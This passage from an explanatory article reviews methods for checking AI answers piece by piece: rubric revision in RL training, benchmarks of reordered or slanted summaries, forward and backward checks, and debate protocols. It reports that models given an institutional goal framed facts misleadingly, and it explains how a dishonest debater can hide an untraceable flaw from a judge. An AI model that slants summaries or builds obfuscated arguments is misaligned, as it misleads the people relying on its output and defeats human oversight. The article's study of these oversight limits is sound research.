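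For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on HealthBench-Hard was 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge, and 13.0 with MetaRubric. On PubMedQA, which has known answers, the figures were 52.6, 72.4 and 78.4 percent. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.3 on HealthBench-Hard and 76.6 percent on PubMedQA without revising the rubric, so rubric revision may be unnecessary for much of the improvement over ordinary GRPO. Each result comes from a single run.

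MetaRubric is also the most elaborate of these repairs. It needs an altered copy of every training prompt, extra scoring, and repeated revision and review. The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, acts as judge, reviser, reviewer and reference, so a misunderstanding could pass every check.

Criteria can change after an auditor has checked them. By the end of training on HealthBench, MetaRubric had revised 45 percent of the 10,448 criteria. Reading the final rubric isn't enough either. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on it from the start, the policy scored only 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model. The original policy had learned from a sequence of rubrics, so an auditor would need a record of all of them, with their dates and weights, to know what it was rewarded for.

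## Errors that no single piece contains

Claim lists and rubrics both rest on the assumption that an answer is sound if every part of it passes. Methods that check reasoning step by step write this down as a formula. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), V(sᵢ) is 1 if step i contains no error, given the problem and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise. Then

correctness of the solution = V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ)

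*Verify to Amplify* (2026) states the assumption that a checker can judge each step from the problem and the preceding steps alone. Its definition also doesn't require the steps to make progress toward a solution, so a page of valid but pointless algebra would pass.

The assumption breaks down when the error lies in how the parts fit together, or when nobody can tell which part contains it.

### True events in a false order

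Suppose Mike is violent towards his partner Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing before the violence, Amy seems to have provoked Mike, although every event described happened. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie from retellings like this.

They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in chronological order, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text one event at a time, presenting each event as happening after the previous ones. The difficulty depends on how much the program shuffled:

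shuffle degree = pairs of events in reversed order / all pairs of events

Ten events make 45 pairs. The easiest lies reverse 80 to 90 percent of the pairs (36 to 40), and the hardest reverse 5 to 15 percent (3 to 6). Annotators read 200 of the lies and found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the story's meaning.

The table shows how often each scorer rated an accurate text above a lie. Guessing would give 50 percent.

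| Scorer | What it checks | Easiest lies (%) | Hardest lies (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single claims | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Claims and the order of events | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even though the model it used, GPT-4o-mini, did much better when given the whole text. The lies arguably do contain false statements, because "then" is a claim about order. But a list of single events leaves out "then", so the false claim is lost before any checking begins.

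DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed as a remedy, puts the order back. It separates events from descriptions, checks each against the source, and compares the order of the confirmed events in the text with their order in the source:

score = α × (share of events confirmed) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions confirmed)

α is the share of claims that are events. If a text has eight events and two descriptions, all true, FActScore would give it 1.0 whatever order the events are in. DoveScore gives it about 0.54 if 16 of the 28 pairs of events are reversed, but 0.91 if only three are. A score of 0.91 is easy to confuse with that of an otherwise accurate text containing one doubtful claim.

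DoveScore beat FActScore by almost 15 points with the same underlying model. But it beat the model alone, reading the whole text, by only one point, and did slightly worse on the hardest lies. So checking the order recovers roughly what splitting the text had lost and adds little more. These results come from small models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger judges may detect more.

### The same facts with a different slant

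A text can also mislead without getting the order of events wrong. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 models 160 scenarios in which someone has to make a decision, each with six facts to treat as true, three in favour of one option and three against. Every model summarized the facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment.

In one scenario, a family is choosing health insurance. The neutral summary gives the most they could pay in a year as $8,900 and calls this limit high. The enrolment summary writes "just $8,900" and presents the lack of ordinary out-of-network cover as an "emergency safety net". Both mention all six facts. A claim extractor would probably turn "just $8,900" into "the annual maximum is $8,900", which is true. (The enrolment summary also adds that the restriction keeps premiums low. None of the six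 facts supports this, so a claim checker could catch it.)

Across the models, the share of summaries that mentioned all six facts fell only from 96.8 to 92.9 percent when the models had a goal. But all 12 models moved favourable facts earlier and used more favourable wording. These shifts correspond only loosely to what readers find misleading. Among the 25 pairs of summaries with the most measured distortion, two annotators judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent among the 25 pairs with the least.

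Missing context can have a similar effect. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that missing background was the main reason headlines in news previews misled, and that adding it was often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

### Steps that don't follow from one another

Some claims can only be judged together with the claims before them. If a problem says x² = 9, then "x = 3" follows only if x must be positive. In the bicarbonate case, an answer might say that the full deficit is 780 mEq, *so* the first dose should be about 150 mEq. Both figures match the reference answer, but the answer leaves out the premise that correcting too fast is dangerous, and without it the second figure doesn't follow from the first.

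A checker can catch this by testing each claim given the earlier ones. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, state the test as

problem ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cᵢ₋₁ ⊨ cᵢ

which means that claim i must hold in every case where the problem's conditions and all the earlier claims hold. BiVerify applies this test in a forward check. A language model lists the solution's key claims in order, including any requirement to find all the solutions, and tests them one at a time with the help of algebra and logic software. Once a claim fails, the method stops relying on anything after it.

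BiVerify accepts a solution only after it passes both a forward check and a backward check, which starts from the final answer and tests it against the conditions in the problem. If the task is to find every x with x² = 9 and the solution gives only 3, it may pass the backward check because 3² is 9, but it should fail the forward check because −3 is missing. After any revision, the solution must pass both checks again.

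Zou and colleagues tested the method on 170 competition problems with seven model settings. Each model first solved a problem, then used the checks to correct its solution.

| Checks used | Correct final answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 45.6 |
| Self-Refine, the best earlier method tested | 52.2 |
| Backward only | 54.4 |
| Forward only | 61.4 |
| Both (BiVerify) | 65.7 |

BiVerify corrected 261 wrong answers and made 22 right ones wrong. The gains were very uneven. GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode off rose from 22.9 to 70.6 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning on stayed at 88.8 percent. The comparison limited each method to the same number of rounds but not the same number of model calls, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The results also count only final answers, so they don't measure how often the forward check detects an invalid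 step in a solution that reaches the right answer, which is the error that only a check of the reasoning can catch.

Testing claims in sequence still requires a judge for much of the checking. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a program to redo the calculations, but a language model to judge whether each deduction follows from its stated premises. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), even strong step-by-step verifiers have trouble finding the first error in a solution.

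Spot checks are also less informative when steps depend on each other. An auditor who confirms one fact in a biography learns that the fact is true, but confirming step 47 of a derivation shows only that it follows from the earlier steps, any of which may be wrong.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes a checker knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They ran debates in which people argued for opposite answers to physics questions, splitting their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until a less expert judge could rule on one of them. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that their opponents couldn't locate.

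A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, although finding its factors is believed to be infeasible. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. An honest opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without learning something about where the factors are.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose any statement A that has an even chance of being true, and assert two things:

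- A
- A implies F

Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, producing four claims of which exactly one is false. Seven rounds produce 128 claims, each with a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one.

Now suppose that an argument has 100 steps, that its conclusion needs all of them, and that a checker is 99 percent sure of each. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

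0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To be 90 percent sure of the conclusion, the checker would have to be about 99.9 percent sure of every step. This calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent, which is itself a guess. Being 99 percent sure of each step is compatible with very different arguments.

| How the errors are related | Chance that all 100 steps are right (%) |
|---|---|
| A single misunderstanding would make every step wrong | 99 |
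| Each step fails independently | 37 |
| Exactly one step is wrong, and it could be any of them | 0 |

The last row describes an obfuscated argument. A checker who sampled ten steps at random would include the flawed one 10 percent of the time, and would still have to recognize the flaw. A score based on the share of correct steps would be 0.99.

Honest arguments can look similar, because they can also be long and depend on every step. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a small claim to side with the honest debater, a level of confidence that Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect. They conclude that a debate can establish only arguments that are small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

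### Betting on the estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate between two models, a prover that defends an answer and an estimator that acts as the critic. The estimator only states probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
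3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low or too high.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

The prover earns points when the next estimate, or at the end the person's judgement, moves in the direction the prover predicted. If the estimator gives a claim a 0.6 probability of being true, the prover says this is too low, and the person finds the claim true, the prover gains 0.4. If the person finds it false, the prover loses 0.6. The estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's. The prover also gets a small reward if the estimator's opening estimate favours the prover's answer.

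Against the obfuscated argument with 100 steps, the estimator can give every step a probability of 0.99. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either. If it picks a step and says that 0.99 is too low, its average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Meanwhile, the estimator can predict that exactly one step is wrong, so the whole argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this in general with computation comparable to the prover's. The full protocol would reach 100 steps through several smaller splits, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split.

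The trouble is that an estimator can use the same numbers against a correct argument. A prover who knows that all 100 steps are right gains only 0.01 by pointing to any one of them. The protocol therefore needs a condition called ρ-stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then however the errors are related,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

For a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100, because a 1 percent doubt about each step can overturn the conclusion with certainty. The paper contrasts this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did. Overturning that majority takes serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, and a 1 percent doubt about each study casts at most 4 percent doubt on the conclusion.

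To win, an honest prover must have a stable way to split its argument and know the right answer to every subclaim. A dishonest prover loses on average even when its argument is unstable. The protocol thus deals with hidden flaws by rejecting any argument unstable enough to hide one, even if the argument is sound. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects the error.

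Stability also affects how many debates training needs. The number needed before the reward provides much information about who is right grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. A 100-step chain split into ten groups of ten has a ρ of 10 at each of two levels, so ρ^d is 100, no better than picking steps at random. With a ρ of 4, ρ^d would be 16.

These theorems describe the best strategies, which ordinary training may not find. There is also little evidence about how often obfuscation arises in practice. Irving writes that most later experiments on supervising advanced models have lacked the power to detect it.

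### What can safely be split

Splitting works best when a mistake in one part doesn't affect the others. If one date in a biography is wrong, the other facts are no less true, and a wrong label on one of 100 claims changes the precision score by only 0.01. Splitting also suits explicit requirements. If a user asks for a summary under 200 words, in French, with two sources, a response that meets each requirement has followed the instructions.

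Long chains of reasoning are safe to split only if the check on each step is almost perfect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and reserve prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A legal or medical argument with 100 linked judgements fits neither method well, unless someone can restate it so that the conclusion still holds if a few of the judgements are wrong.

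Emphasis and overall impression cannot be split into pieces at all. An answer to the bicarbonate question could open with the full 780 mEq in bold and leave the first dose of 150 mEq and the warning about overcorrection to the last line. This answer could meet every criterion in the rubric, but a hurried reader might take 780 mEq as the dose.

Barnes and Christiano found a version of this problem in their debates, where a debater could imply something false using only true claims. They added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given all the claims so far. This lets an opponent challenge the implication directly, but someone then has to judge the claims as a whole.
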